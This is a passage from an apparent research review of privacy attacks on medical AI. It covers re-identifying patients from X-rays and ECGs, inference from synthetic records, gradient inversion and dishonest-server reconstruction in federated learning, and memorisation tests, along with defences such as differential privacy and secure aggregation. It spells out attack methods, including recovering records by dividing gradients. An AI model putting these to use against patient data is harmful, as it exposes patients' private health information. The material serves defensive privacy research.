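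| Other patients in the pool | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 84% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 178 | 0.5% |

An attacker would do much better by ranking the images and taking the top one. When Packhäuser and colleagues did this, the top image showed the right patient 99.6% of the time, and up to 94.4% of the time on datasets from other sources. Ranking also becomes less accurate in a larger pool, because each added patient could outrank the right one. If each wrong patient had a one in 100,000 chance of outscoring the real match, the attacker would fail about 1% of the time among 1,000 patients, 26% among 30,000, and almost always among a million. If the target isn't in the dataset, the top image is always wrong.

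Other researchers have since applied matching to MRI scans, in *Few-Shot Fingerprinting Subject Re-Identification in 3D-MRI and 2D-X-Ray* (2025), and to eye images, in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026). Hospitals can also use the technique legitimately, to find scans that staff have filed under the wrong patient.

### Matching heartbeats

The shape of a heartbeat depends partly on the anatomy of the heart, so an ECG can also identify people. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, using recordings of just over 100 people from five public datasets. Their attacker has recordings labelled with the identities of some of these people but doesn't know which of them are in the target data. The attack cuts each recording into eight-second pieces, and a network scores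 how well each piece matches each known person. If the best score is below a cut-off, the attack labels the piece "unknown".

The attack was correct about 85% of the time. It missed 12.8% of the people the attacker knew and wrongly flagged 15.6% of strangers. That false-positive rate would be a serious problem in a large dataset. If the attacker knew ten people in a dataset of 1,000, the attack would flag about nine of those ten and 154 strangers.

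Even 85% may be optimistic for an attack across different days. The attacker's examples seem to come from the same recordings as the test pieces, and a person's ECG changes with age, illness and sensor position. The five datasets also used different equipment, which could have helped the network tell people apart. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) puts ECG recognition at 75% to 100%, depending on the device, the recording length and the time between recordings.

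The attack could identify a Zio patient even if the leaked recording is labeled only with a serial number. Someone with a named ECG of the patient could search the leaked recordings for a similar heartbeat, without needing iRhythm's list of names. This should be easier with two weeks of data per patient than with eight seconds, although a search among millions of patients would still produce many false matches.

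### Synthetic records

Hospitals can also share artificial health records, which a generator produces after learning the patterns in real ones. These records don't belong to anyone, but an attacker can still use them to infer facts about a real patient. The attacker finds the artificial records most similar to what is known about the patient and reads off the missing value. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) uses this nearest-neighbour attack and compares it with the same attack on separate data, so that guesses anyone could make from general patterns don't count as a leak.

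*Synthetic Survival Data Generation for Heart Failure Prognosis Using Deep Generative Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison with artificial heart-failure patients. Its privacy test trains models on the artificial records, then measures how well they predict details of real patients whose data was used to train the generator and of real patients whose data was not. If the predictions were right 70% of the time for the first group and 68% for the second, only two percentage points would come from the use of a patient's data in training.

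Useful artificial data has to allow some inference. If smokers in the real data have more lung disease, the artificial data must show this too, and anyone can then infer that a smoker they know is more likely to have it. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2022) compared five generators on records of 188,743 and 20,499 patients from two US medical centres. It found a trade-off between usefulness and privacy, and no generator was best at everything. A simple method that drew every value separately reproduced how common each condition was, but lost the links between conditions. On the smaller dataset, it was the least useful method on average.

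The attacker can also target every patient in the original data at once. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes them as more serious than membership inference, because a membership attacker must already know what the record contains.

### What removing names does and doesn't prevent

Removing names stops a curious employee or a thief from opening a file and seeing whose it is. It also makes stolen records much less useful for insurance fraud. Both benefits depend on removing identifying information properly. In 2017, Google planned to publish 100,000 chest X-rays with the US National Institutes of Health. Packhäuser and colleagues report that the release was cancelled two days beforehand, after the institutes warned Google that the images still contained personal information.

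Even perfectly removing names and other identifying details from health data leaves information about the patient's body. Anyone can still estimate a patient's age or sex from an unnamed X-ray, and anyone with a second, named X-ray can try to match the two. US privacy rules let hospitals treat data as de-identified if they remove 18 kinds of identifier, including biometric ones such as fingerprints, and don't know of a way to identify the patients from the rest. However, according to *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, ECGs do not count as protected health information, and researchers publish them because they think nobody is likely to link them to a person. The matching results make that assumption harder to accept.

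For ordinary fields, hospitals can share coarser values, such as a ten-year age band or a region instead of a postcode. A method called k-anonymity makes these values coarse enough that at least *k* people share every combination. With *k* = 20, an attacker who knows only those fields has at most a 5% chance of picking the right record. An attacker who knows something else about the patient can often rule out some of the 20 records, and if all 20 people have the same disease, the attacker learns the patient's diagnosis without finding the right record. The method also doesn't suit scans, because no two people have the same chest X-ray.

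### Defences that researchers have measured

Degrading the whole image makes trait prediction less accurate but doesn't prevent it. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race with an AUC above 0.95 from X-rays of 160 by 160 pixels or larger. Accuracy fell at lower resolutions, but even at 4 by 4 pixels, far too few for a diagnosis, the predictions were better than random guesses. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

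More selective defences try to remove the trait and keep the medical content. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, either blanked out everything beyond the area around the lungs or cropped the X-ray to a box around them, then measured how well race could be predicted from a diagnostic model's internal numbers. Askari and Golnari instead edited embeddings with LEACE, a method that removes whatever a simple linear classifier could use to predict a trait. The table shows the AUC for each trait before and after each defence, with a small neural network as the attacker for LEACE.

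| Defence | Race | Sex | Age group | Loss in diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking, tested at another hospital | 0.62 to 0.57 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.05 |
| Cropping, tested at another hospital | 0.62 to 0.59 | Not tested | Not tested | Under 0.01 |
| LEACE on BiomedCLIP embeddings | 0.68 to 0.59 | 0.91 to 0.79 | 0.82 to 0.56 | About 0.02 |
| LEACE on RAD-DINO embeddings | 0.80 to 0.67 | 1.00 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.69 | About 0.01 |

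Sutariya and Petersen set out to reduce racial bias in diagnosis, and they recommend cropping for that purpose. Cropping looks much weaker as a privacy defence. At the hospital that supplied the training data, neither method made a meaningful difference to race prediction. Cropping also does little to protect the image itself, since Gichoya and colleagues could predict race from only a ninth of an image.

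LEACE worked better, but it removed little of the information about sex from the RAD-DINO embeddings. A linear classifier's AUC for sex fell from 1.00 to 0.68, but the small neural network still recovered sex almost perfectly. A hospital that tested only with a linear classifier would therefore overestimate the protection. LEACE also left the risk of membership inference unchanged.

Rohanian and colleagues built their defence into training by attaching extra networks to predict age, sex and ethnicity from the COVID-19 model's internal numbers. They then adjusted the model so that those predictions got worse while its diagnoses stayed accurate. The model worked as well as before on patients from other hospitals. Developers have to choose which traits to protect, so this method offers no assurance about traits they leave out.

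## Reconstructing patient records from models and training updates

A reconstruction attack tries to recover all or part of a training record from a finished model, or from the updates that hospitals exchange in federated learning. The attacker can start without any part of the patient's record. Updates are usually easier to attack because each one comes from far fewer records than the finished model does.

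### How federated learning works

A single hospital often has too few cases of a disease to train a good model, and privacy laws make it hard to pool records with other hospitals. Federated learning lets them train a model together without pooling anything. Ali, Naeem and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning for Privacy Preservation in Smart Healthcare Systems*, describe the usual steps:

1. A central server chooses the task, the model and the training settings, and decides which hospitals or devices will take part.
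2. The server sends every participant the same model.
3. Each participant trains the model on its own records.
4. Each participant sends back an update, which tells the server how to change the parameters.
5. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more records, and applies the result to the shared model. Then the next round begins.

In the simplest version, the update is the gradient from one batch, the group of records that a model processes in a single training step. In federated averaging, each participant takes several steps and sends only the total change.

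Federated learning keeps patient records in the hospital, so a thief who breaks into the central server finds no scans there. The server receives only model updates, each a list of perhaps millions of small numbers that looks nothing like an X-ray. Ali and colleagues write that sharing only gradients gives users privacy, but they also warn that someone who gets into the server could extract information about patients.

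### Recovering a record by division

The simplest leak takes one line of arithmetic. A neuron in the first layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results together, and adds one more parameter called the bias. For a record with two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, it calculates:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

During training, the hospital works out how quickly the model's error changes as *z* changes. Call that slope *c*. Raising the bias by a small amount raises *z* by the same amount, so the bias gradient is *c*. Raising *w*₁ by that amount raises *z* by *x*₁ times as much, so the gradient for *w*₁ is *c* × *x*₁. Dividing one by the other cancels *c* and leaves the patient's measurement:

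weight gradient ÷ bias gradient = (*c* × *x*₁) ÷ *c* = *x*₁

Suppose a hospital sends a bias gradient of 0.5 and weight gradients of 0.1 and 0.35. The server divides each weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets 0.2 and 0.7, which are the exact values in the patient's record. The division works whenever the record activates the neuron and the bias gradient isn't zero.

A batch normally mixes records together. Suppose a second patient, with the record (0.6, 0.3) and a slope of 0.3, activates the same neuron. The bias gradients add up to 0.8 and the weight gradients to 0.28 and 0.44. Division now gives (0.35, 0.55), which is neither patient's record. (Averaging over the batch divides every gradient by two, which makes no difference to the answer.)

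The server can still separate the two records if some other neuron responds only to the first patient. It recovers the first patient's record from that neuron, calculates what the patient contributed to the mixed neuron's gradients, and subtracts it. This leaves a bias gradient of 0.3 and weight gradients of 0.18 and 0.09. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the second patient's record, (0.6, 0.3). *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) repeats this subtraction until no neuron responds to just one remaining record. The server also needs each record's label, which it finds by trying every possible label until the calculated gradient matches the one it received. The same check shows whether a recovered record is genuine or a mixture.

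Tests of the attack used eight public datasets and a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. None of the data was medical, but one dataset came from smartphone motion sensors, which resemble those in many wearables. The table shows the share of records the attack recovered from a single update.

| Data and server | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photos, honest server | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
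| Motion data, honest server | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Motion data, server that adjusted the model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Here, an honest server follows the rules of federated learning but studies the updates it receives. The dishonest server used a batch of similar data to choose new biases so that some neurons would respond to only one or a few records. Unusual records were reconstructed first because they activate neurons that few other records activate. Knolle and colleagues found that unusual records were also the most exposed to membership inference.

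These results depend on a simple set-up, in which the network was untrained and had only two layers, and the participant took a single training step. The attack also needs a first layer in which every neuron receives the whole record, whereas most image networks start by sliding small filters across the image. The attack therefore seems a more direct threat to small models that use sensor readings or blood tests than to models that analyse scans.

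### Gradient inversion in deep networks

For a deep network, the attacker usually can't calculate the input directly and has to search for it. This search is called gradient inversion:

1. The attacker starts with a guess, such as random noise or an average chest X-ray.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the same version of the model that the hospital used and calculates the gradient it would have produced.
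3. The attacker compares this with the gradient the hospital sent.
4. The attacker changes the pixels slightly to make the two gradients more alike, and repeats the process thousands of times.

In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the image *x* that minimises:

distance between *g*(*x*) and *g*\* + penalty for an unrealistic image

Here *g*\* is the gradient from the hospital and *g*(*x*) is the gradient that the guess *x* would produce. The penalty discourages speckled images, which can match the hospital's gradient without showing anything recognizable.

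Larger batches make the search harder because the attacker has to reconstruct many images at once from a single averaged gradient. More local training steps make it harder still, because each step changes the model and the hospital calculates most of its gradients on versions the attacker never sees.

*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) tested the attack on chest X-rays with nine simulated hospitals. Eight had between 8 and 512 training images and used batches of four or eight. The ninth had one image. The attacker controlled an honest server and started from an average of X-rays in another public collection.

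Only the ninth hospital leaked its image. Its reconstructions were closer to the original than the average X-ray was, and image-matching software could link them to the right patient. Late in training, the attack on the other hospitals produced convincing chest X-rays, but none matched an image in the training set.

This experiment handled batch normalisation more realistically than earlier work. Many image networks use this technique to rescale values inside the network according to their average and spread in the current batch. Earlier attacks assumed that the hospital kept these statistics fixed, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues let them change, as they do in ordinary training. It is much less realistic for a hospital to train on one image, but a participant in the IoMT could be one patient's phone or heart monitor. Averaging many readings from the same person might hide each reading but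 still reveal a good deal about the person.

Newer networks seem to resist image reconstruction fairly well when the server follows the training protocol. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, attacked five modern image classifiers under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one photo per update and a known label. Only one network yielded a partly recognisable image. Small design choices mattered a lot. Two versions of an older network, ResNet-18, differed only in the order of operations inside each block, but only one leaked recognisable images.

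They also tried starting the attack from the correct photo with noise added. For the resistant networks, the reconstruction was only about as good as the starting image, so most of the detail came from that image, not the gradient. This is a particular problem in medical experiments because chest X-rays look much more alike than everyday photos do. An attacker who starts from an average chest X-ray will end up with something that looks like a chest X-ray even if the update leaked nothing.

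Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore measured how similar the average X-ray was to the original before the attack began. It scored 0.37 on a scale where 1 means identical, so a reconstruction that scores 0.37 is no closer to the original than the average X-ray. Even reconstructions that scored about 0.5 were not recognisable.

No batch size makes every model safe. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) calls batches smaller than 32 unsafe, yet batches of four and eight did not leak in the chest X-ray test. These results may differ partly because some of the strongest early attacks assumed the server already knew the labels and the batch statistics. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, however, recovered nearly all of a batch of 128 photos from a simple network.

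This uncertainty has already affected a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the model updates might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the providers did not extend the pilot. Valadi and colleagues, most of whom work for the federated learning company Scaleout Systems, present this as a result of poor risk assessment. But their experiments used photos, while the pilot used tables of patient data. They acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other kinds of data, so the regulator's caution was reasonable.

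### What a dishonest server can recover

A dishonest server can change the shared model before sending it out, so that the records no longer mix. *ARES* (2026) considers a server that changes only the parameters, because participants would probably notice a change to the network's design. An outsider who briefly breaks into the server could do the same.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work on tables of numbers. The server gives many neurons the same weights but different biases, so each starts responding at a different threshold. Two neighbouring neurons then respond to the same records, except for any that fall between their thresholds. The server can isolate those records by comparing the two neurons' gradients. If there is only one, the server can recover it exactly. If there are several, it moves the thresholds in the next round and tries again.

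Tables once seemed safer than images partly because an attacker could not tell whether a reconstruction was right. A false row of blood results looks much like a real one, whereas a blurred face is visibly wrong. Diana and colleagues add an algebraic test that shows whether a slice contains exactly one record. Their attack assumes that each participant uses all its records in a single training step, which makes the same records easier to find again in later rounds.

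The most detailed medical test of a dishonest server used text. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues, 2026) simulated six hospitals that trained a small language model on discharge summaries, diagnostic reports and radiology reports. The software split each document into sequences of 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. The server inserted an extra layer that sorted the tokens into 1,000 bins, then recovered a numerical code for each token by the same division as in the example above.

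The attack exactly recovered 65% to 70% of sequences from discharge summaries with batches of 64, and 27% to 29% with batches of 256. The best result on any dataset was about 75%. Larger batches put more tokens in the same bin, and the mixture usually decodes to a common word, so rare medical terms tend to disappear first. *Aegis* (2026) describes the same limit for medical images, where reconstructions become blends of several images once a batch contains more images than the altered layer has neurons.

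The reconstructed text also contained about 75% of the clinical terms in each dataset. A term counted as recovered if it appeared anywhere in the output, so this figure does not measure the share of each patient's diagnoses that the attacker learned. The test also could not show how many real names would leak, because the source documents had already been stripped of identifying details.

Parampottupadam and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions favoured the attack. The server saw each hospital's update separately, and the setup used neither secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, nor differential privacy. The extra layer also made the model 1.4% larger, which a routine size check would catch. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that dishonest servers are not a serious threat in practice, because participants can run statistical checks on a model before they train it. These checks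 can only help hospitals that run them, and Parampottupadam and colleagues say that no current production system makes hospitals verify the model they receive.

### Inverting a finished model

Only the server and its operators normally see individual updates, while many people may be able to use or download the finished model. Its parameters combine the effects of every training record, which makes any one record harder to recover.

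The oldest approach is model inversion. The attacker chooses a label and adjusts an image until the model is very confident that the label fits. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues used this method to recover recognisable faces from a face recognition system. The attack worked well because each label stood for one person. In a diagnostic model, the label "pneumonia" may cover thousands of patients, so the attack would at best produce a typical X-ray of pneumonia. The attacker might learn from it which features the model uses to identify pneumonia, but would not recover any patient's record.

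*An Analysis of the Vulnerability of Two Common Deep Learning-Based Medical Image...* (Subbanna, Wilms and colleagues, 2021) came closer to recovering individual patients' data. It describes attacks on U-Net and SegNet, two networks that divide a brain MRI into types of tissue. Both compress the scan into a shorter list of numbers before producing their output. The researchers trained a second network on 30 other people's scans to turn those numbers back into images, then used it to reconstruct the 10 scans that had trained the original model. They rotated the groups to reconstruct all 40 scans.

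The reconstructions were blurred, but 30 of the 40 for U-Net and 26 of the 40 for SegNet resembled the correct original more than any other scan. Random guessing would get about one right. However, the researchers gave the attacker the compressed version of every private scan, which a real attacker would have to steal or infer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that someone can extract scans from a model file, but much better evidence that a company should not treat compressed scans as anonymous.

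### Memorisation in image generators and language models

A model has memorised a record if it can reproduce details that it could not have produced without training on that record. Extraction means recovering those details from the model. Models that generate images or text are the natural targets because their output has the same form as their training data.

An image generator learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. A hospital might use one to create artificial scans for research, but the generator may sometimes produce a near-copy of a real patient's scan. An attacker can generate thousands of images and look for ones that recur, though without the training set it is hard to tell whether a given image is a copy. The developer can check by comparing each generated scan with its closest match in the training data and its closest match among scans of patients outside that data.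 If the generated scans are consistently much closer to the training data, the generator is probably copying.

For language models, the attacker can generate a large amount of text and look for passages that are far more predictable to the target model than to another model. A passage about one patient's unusual illness should be predictable only to a model trained on it, whereas a common phrase such as "no acute distress" will be predictable to both. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models for healthcare applications*, note that models memorise rare sequences much more often than common ones, which puts patients with rare diseases at greater risk.

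Their review says that medical language models can reproduce patient details, but doesn't say how much anyone has recovered. The evidence from clinical notes is weaker than this suggests. In 2021, Lehman and colleagues tried to recover personal identifiers from a model trained on such notes. Simple probes did not work, although they thought more advanced attacks might.

### Testing a model trained on health records

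Some newer models learn from sequences of codes for a patient's diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results instead of from written notes. The model learns to predict what comes next in the sequence, and hospitals can then adapt this "foundation model" to many tasks. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents six tests for such models and applies them to EHRMamba2, which was trained on a public set of de-identified hospital records.

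The most revealing test gave the model the start of a patient's record, with any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis removed, and had it generate many continuations. The test flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

| Sensitive diagnosis | Patients who have it | Flags from age alone | Flags from 10 codes | Flags from 50 codes | Share of 50-code flags that were right |
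|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 5% | 0 | 6 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 7% | 0 | 49 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health condition | 6% | 0 | 8 | 202 | 72% |

Someone who knew only a patient's age learned nothing useful. With 50 codes, the flags were right far more often than chance, but they covered only 2% to 11% of the patients who had each type of condition.

A model can correctly predict a patient's condition without having memorised their record. For one patient, the model predicted HIV when the record showed a very low count of a type of immune cell, and a good doctor might suspect the same. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more concerned about a 48-year-old whose record contained little beyond a history of falls and a short emergency visit. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. But alcohol is a common cause of falls, so this prediction may also reflect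 a general pattern.

To tell the two explanations apart, they changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model may have memorized one patient's record. In the two cases they describe in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction stayed much the same at similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. This test needs little computation but is indirect. Retraining the model without the patient would give a clearer answer but require much more computation.

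Another test compared 100 generated codes with what had really happened to each patient. Longer prompts produced closer matches, but the best matches consisted mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results. A model can therefore reproduce much of a record without revealing anything sensitive, but a single correct code for HIV could do serious harm.

The tests found no clear case of the model reproducing a patient's private history. They also show that an attacker would need to know a lot beforehand. Anyone who has the first 50 codes of a patient's hospital record has probably stolen the whole record and wouldn't need the model to get the rest. The model would be more useful to an insurer that holds a few years of a patient's claims and wants to guess what is missing, which it could help with even if it hadn't memorised any patient's record.

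## Protecting the patients whose data trains a model

Membership inference and reconstruction work because each patient's record affects the trained model. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on that effect. Developers achieve it by adding random noise during training, which usually makes the model worse at diagnosis. Other protections, such as encryption and access control, need not affect the diagnosis, but each fails to prevent some attacks.

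### What differential privacy guarantees

Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes an extra record. Training involves chance, so the same method can produce many different models from either dataset. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a review of 74 studies, give the standard definition. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *O*:

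Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

*D* and *D*′ are the two datasets, in either order. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one record can make any result. Delta (δ) is an allowance for results that break this limit, and it has to be very small. If δ were one in 20,000, a program could pick one of 20,000 patients at random, publish that patient's whole record and still satisfy the definition. The noise that developers normally use doesn't expose whole records like this, but they still aim to keep δ at or below one divided by the number of records.

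When δ is zero, the definition also limits what an attacker can learn from any attack. The table shows the worst case for one record.

| ε | One record can make a result likelier by a factor of | A 10% suspicion of membership can rise to | Highest possible attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 20 | 69% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 0.99995 |

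An ε of 10 therefore guarantees almost nothing about membership. Real attacks usually succeed much less often than the guarantee allows, and Mohammadi and colleagues report that private training has made them less successful even at moderate values of ε. But that evidence comes from experiments with known attacks, and the guarantee would do little to protect a hospital's patients from a stronger one.

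### Training with clipping and noise

The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, changes ordinary training as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient for each one.
2. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a set limit down to that limit.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and uses the result to update the model.
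4. A privacy accountant, a program that tracks the total, works out how much of the allowed ε has gone. Training stops before the total exceeds the budget.

A gradient of (3, 4) has a length of 5. If the limit is 1, clipping shortens the gradient to (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction but has a fifth of the influence.

Suppose the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. If 500 ordinary X-rays each push the model by 0.6 in the same direction, their combined push is 300 and the noise hardly matters. A single patient with a rare disease can push the model by at most 1 in some other direction, which the noise can hide. This protects the patient but also makes the disease harder for the model to learn.

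### A guarantee for a record or for a patient

Most medical studies apply the guarantee to each record, although many patients contribute several. When δ is zero, removing one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, and removing ten can change it by a factor of up to *e*^(10ε). A guarantee of ε = 1 per record therefore weakens to ε = 10 for a patient with ten records, and the highest possible attack AUC rises from 0.73 to 0.99995. A nonzero δ also grows, by a factor of up to about 13,000 in this example.

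Developers can fix this by treating all of a patient's records as one unit. The program samples them together, combines their gradients and clips the result, so a woman with 18 mammograms has no more influence than a woman with one. This requires knowing which records belong to the same patient, and some public datasets don't include that information.

Protecting each patient's records as a whole is useful even if nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records shifts the model's predictions for that patient's future records, even after the patient's health has changed. The model seems to rely partly on recognising the patient instead of the disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Limiting each patient's influence on training should also reduce this effect.

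A low ε in a paper or sales brochure means little unless the reader knows which unit the guarantee protects, such as an image or a patient. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), for example, applies its guarantee to each image. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives advice on checking such guarantees.

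### Did private training protect the most exposed patients?

Knolle and colleagues, who found a small group of patients highly exposed to membership inference, also tested differentially private training on ECGs and mammograms. They set the privacy guarantee per record and measured the risk per patient, again with 200 target models. Each reduction in ε made the attack less successful.

At ε = 1, some patients still had attack scores above the limit that the guarantee implies for a single record. Knolle and colleagues calculated this limit from the exact noise they used, so it is tighter than the 0.73 in the table. The excess is consistent with the guarantee, which doesn't cover patients with several records, and the mammogram dataset has more than 18 images per woman on average. Some of the excess could also be chance, because each patient's score is the highest of several uncertain ones.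 No patients exceeded the limits at larger values of ε, but those limits are looser.

Knolle and colleagues conclude that fully protecting everyone requires a privacy guarantee for each patient. They show the effect on diagnosis only in graphs, which probably overstate how much accuracy a hospital would lose. The team tuned the private models once, at ε = 100, and expects that tuning them separately for each privacy level would have improved the models' diagnoses.

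They also write that other researchers have trained models with strong privacy guarantees and lost very little accuracy. But Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted these tools.

### The cost in accuracy

How much accuracy a model loses in private training depends heavily on what it learned beforehand. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models on five chest X-ray datasets with 591,884 images in total. The models detect four conditions, including pneumonia, and identify X-rays with no finding. The table shows their average diagnostic AUC.

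| What the model had already learned from | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary photos with labels | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary photos without labels | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Other chest X-rays, with private training | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Other chest X-rays, without private training | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

A model that already recognises pneumonia needs only small adjustments, so the noise added for privacy reduces its performance less. For models pretrained on X-rays, tightening ε from 9 to 1 lowered performance by only about 0.01, so a hospital that has accepted the loss at ε = 9 may as well choose the stronger guarantee.

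Even the best private model made more mistakes. At ε up to 1, its average sensitivity fell from 81% to 78%, and the share of healthy results it correctly cleared fell from 78% to 72%. It would miss a given finding in about 31 more of every 1,000 patients who have it and raise about 60 more false alarms for every 1,000 who don't.

The model in the table's best row was first trained on 153,255 X-rays of other patients, whom the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. Extending the guarantee to them, with an ε of about 8, lowers performance by another 0.05. All these guarantees are per X-ray, not per patient, so full protection would probably lower performance further.

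Training fewer parameters helps because the program then adds noise to fewer of them. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. This roughly halved the best model's loss, from 0.038 to 0.018 on one dataset and from 0.055 to 0.025 on another.

Performance drops most on small datasets. On the smallest of the five, with 12,000 training images, the model pretrained on labelled photos fell from an AUC of 0.89 to 0.59 at ε up to 1, while the model pretrained on X-rays fell only from 0.94 to about 0.91.

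Mohammadi and colleagues collected results for other kinds of medical data. The methods and datasets differ too much to compare rows fairly, but each row shows how much performance the model lost in one experiment when privacy protection was added.

| Data | Measure | No privacy | Looser privacy | Stricter privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | AUC | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8) | 0.920 (ε = 0.5) |
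| Speech disorders | Accuracy | 99.1% | 95.3% (ε = 7.5) | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) |
| Close-up skin images | Accuracy | 69.1% | 61.2% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |
| Intensive care recordings over time | Accuracy | 88.5% | 78.2% (ε = 10) | 75.3% (ε = 2) |
| Brain-wave and other sensors | Accuracy | 99.3% | Not reported | 98.7% (ε = 1) |

Averages can hide larger losses in small groups. In the X-ray study, the models usually performed worst for patients aged 70 or over at ε up to 1. The AUC gap between the best and worst age groups grew from 0.039 to 0.044 for the best model, and from 0.050 to 0.062 for the one first trained on unlabelled photos. These increases are modest, and older patients were not rare in the data.

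Much less is known about how differential privacy affects accuracy for rare diseases. Only five of the 74 studies in the review examined how privacy affected different groups of patients, and those five compared patients by age, sex or race. The accuracy loss is likely to be larger for rare diseases, because clipping and noise suppress the influence that a few unusual patients have on a model. But rare-disease clinics also have the most to gain from differential privacy, because their patients are the most exposed to membership inference.

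### Other protections and what they leave open

| Protection | What it stops or hinders | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | A server reading one hospital's update | Attacks on the combined update and the finished model |
| Encrypted computation | The computer's operator reading records | Whatever the decrypted result reveals |
| Protected hardware | Cloud staff or intruders reading records in memory | Whatever the result reveals, and leaks from the hardware |
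| Coarser outputs | Attacks that need precise scores | Attacks that use only labels or the model's parameters |
| Query limits | Copying a model, or testing thousands of people | A membership test on one person |
| Access control | Attacks by strangers | Insiders, stolen logins and models already published |
| Synthetic data | Reading real records in a shared dataset | Inferred traits and near-copies of real records |

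**Secure aggregation** lets a server add up updates without seeing any individual one. Suppose three hospitals want to send 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 50, 20 and 35, the hospitals might send 74, −8 and −54. The server can't work out any hospital's update from these numbers, but the secrets cancel out when it adds them, giving the correct total of 12. Gradient inversion becomes harder because the server sees only this total, which mixes information from all the hospitals' records. But if two of the three hospitals collude with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the total and expose the third hospital's.

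**Encrypted computation** has two main forms. With homomorphic encryption, a cloud company runs the model on an encrypted scan and returns an encrypted answer that only the hospital can read. With secure multiparty computation, the hospital splits each value into random-looking pieces and gives them to different companies. A blood pressure of 120 might become 973 and −853. The companies calculate on their pieces, and none of them sees the patient's reading unless they collude.

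In *Privacy-Preserving and Trustworthy Deep Learning for Medical Imaging*, Sedghighadikolaei and Yavuz (2024) rate homomorphic encryption as slow and heavy on computation, but light on communication. They rate multiparty computation as moderate in speed and computation, but heavy on communication. They rate protected hardware, which decrypts data only inside an isolated part of the processor, as low in delay, computation and communication. However, its security has no mathematical proof, and attackers may be able to infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

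None of these methods changes the answer the user receives. If a model gives a patient's X-ray an unusually high score, it still does so when the processing is encrypted, and a membership attack can use that score.

**Coarser outputs** remove some of this information. A tool that rounds to the nearest 10% gives the same answer for scores of 0.91 and 0.94. Even if the tool returns only a label, an attacker can gradually alter a record until the label changes. Records from the training data often need more alteration than others. This attack takes many queries, so coarser outputs work better alongside a query limit. Doctors also lose information they might use to decide which scan to read first.

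A query limit does little on its own against the attack Knolle and colleagues tested, because the attack can work with only one query about the patient. Monitoring for suspicious queries may not help much either. Their attack on public X-ray models drew its comparison X-rays from the records it was already testing, so the extra queries would not stand out.

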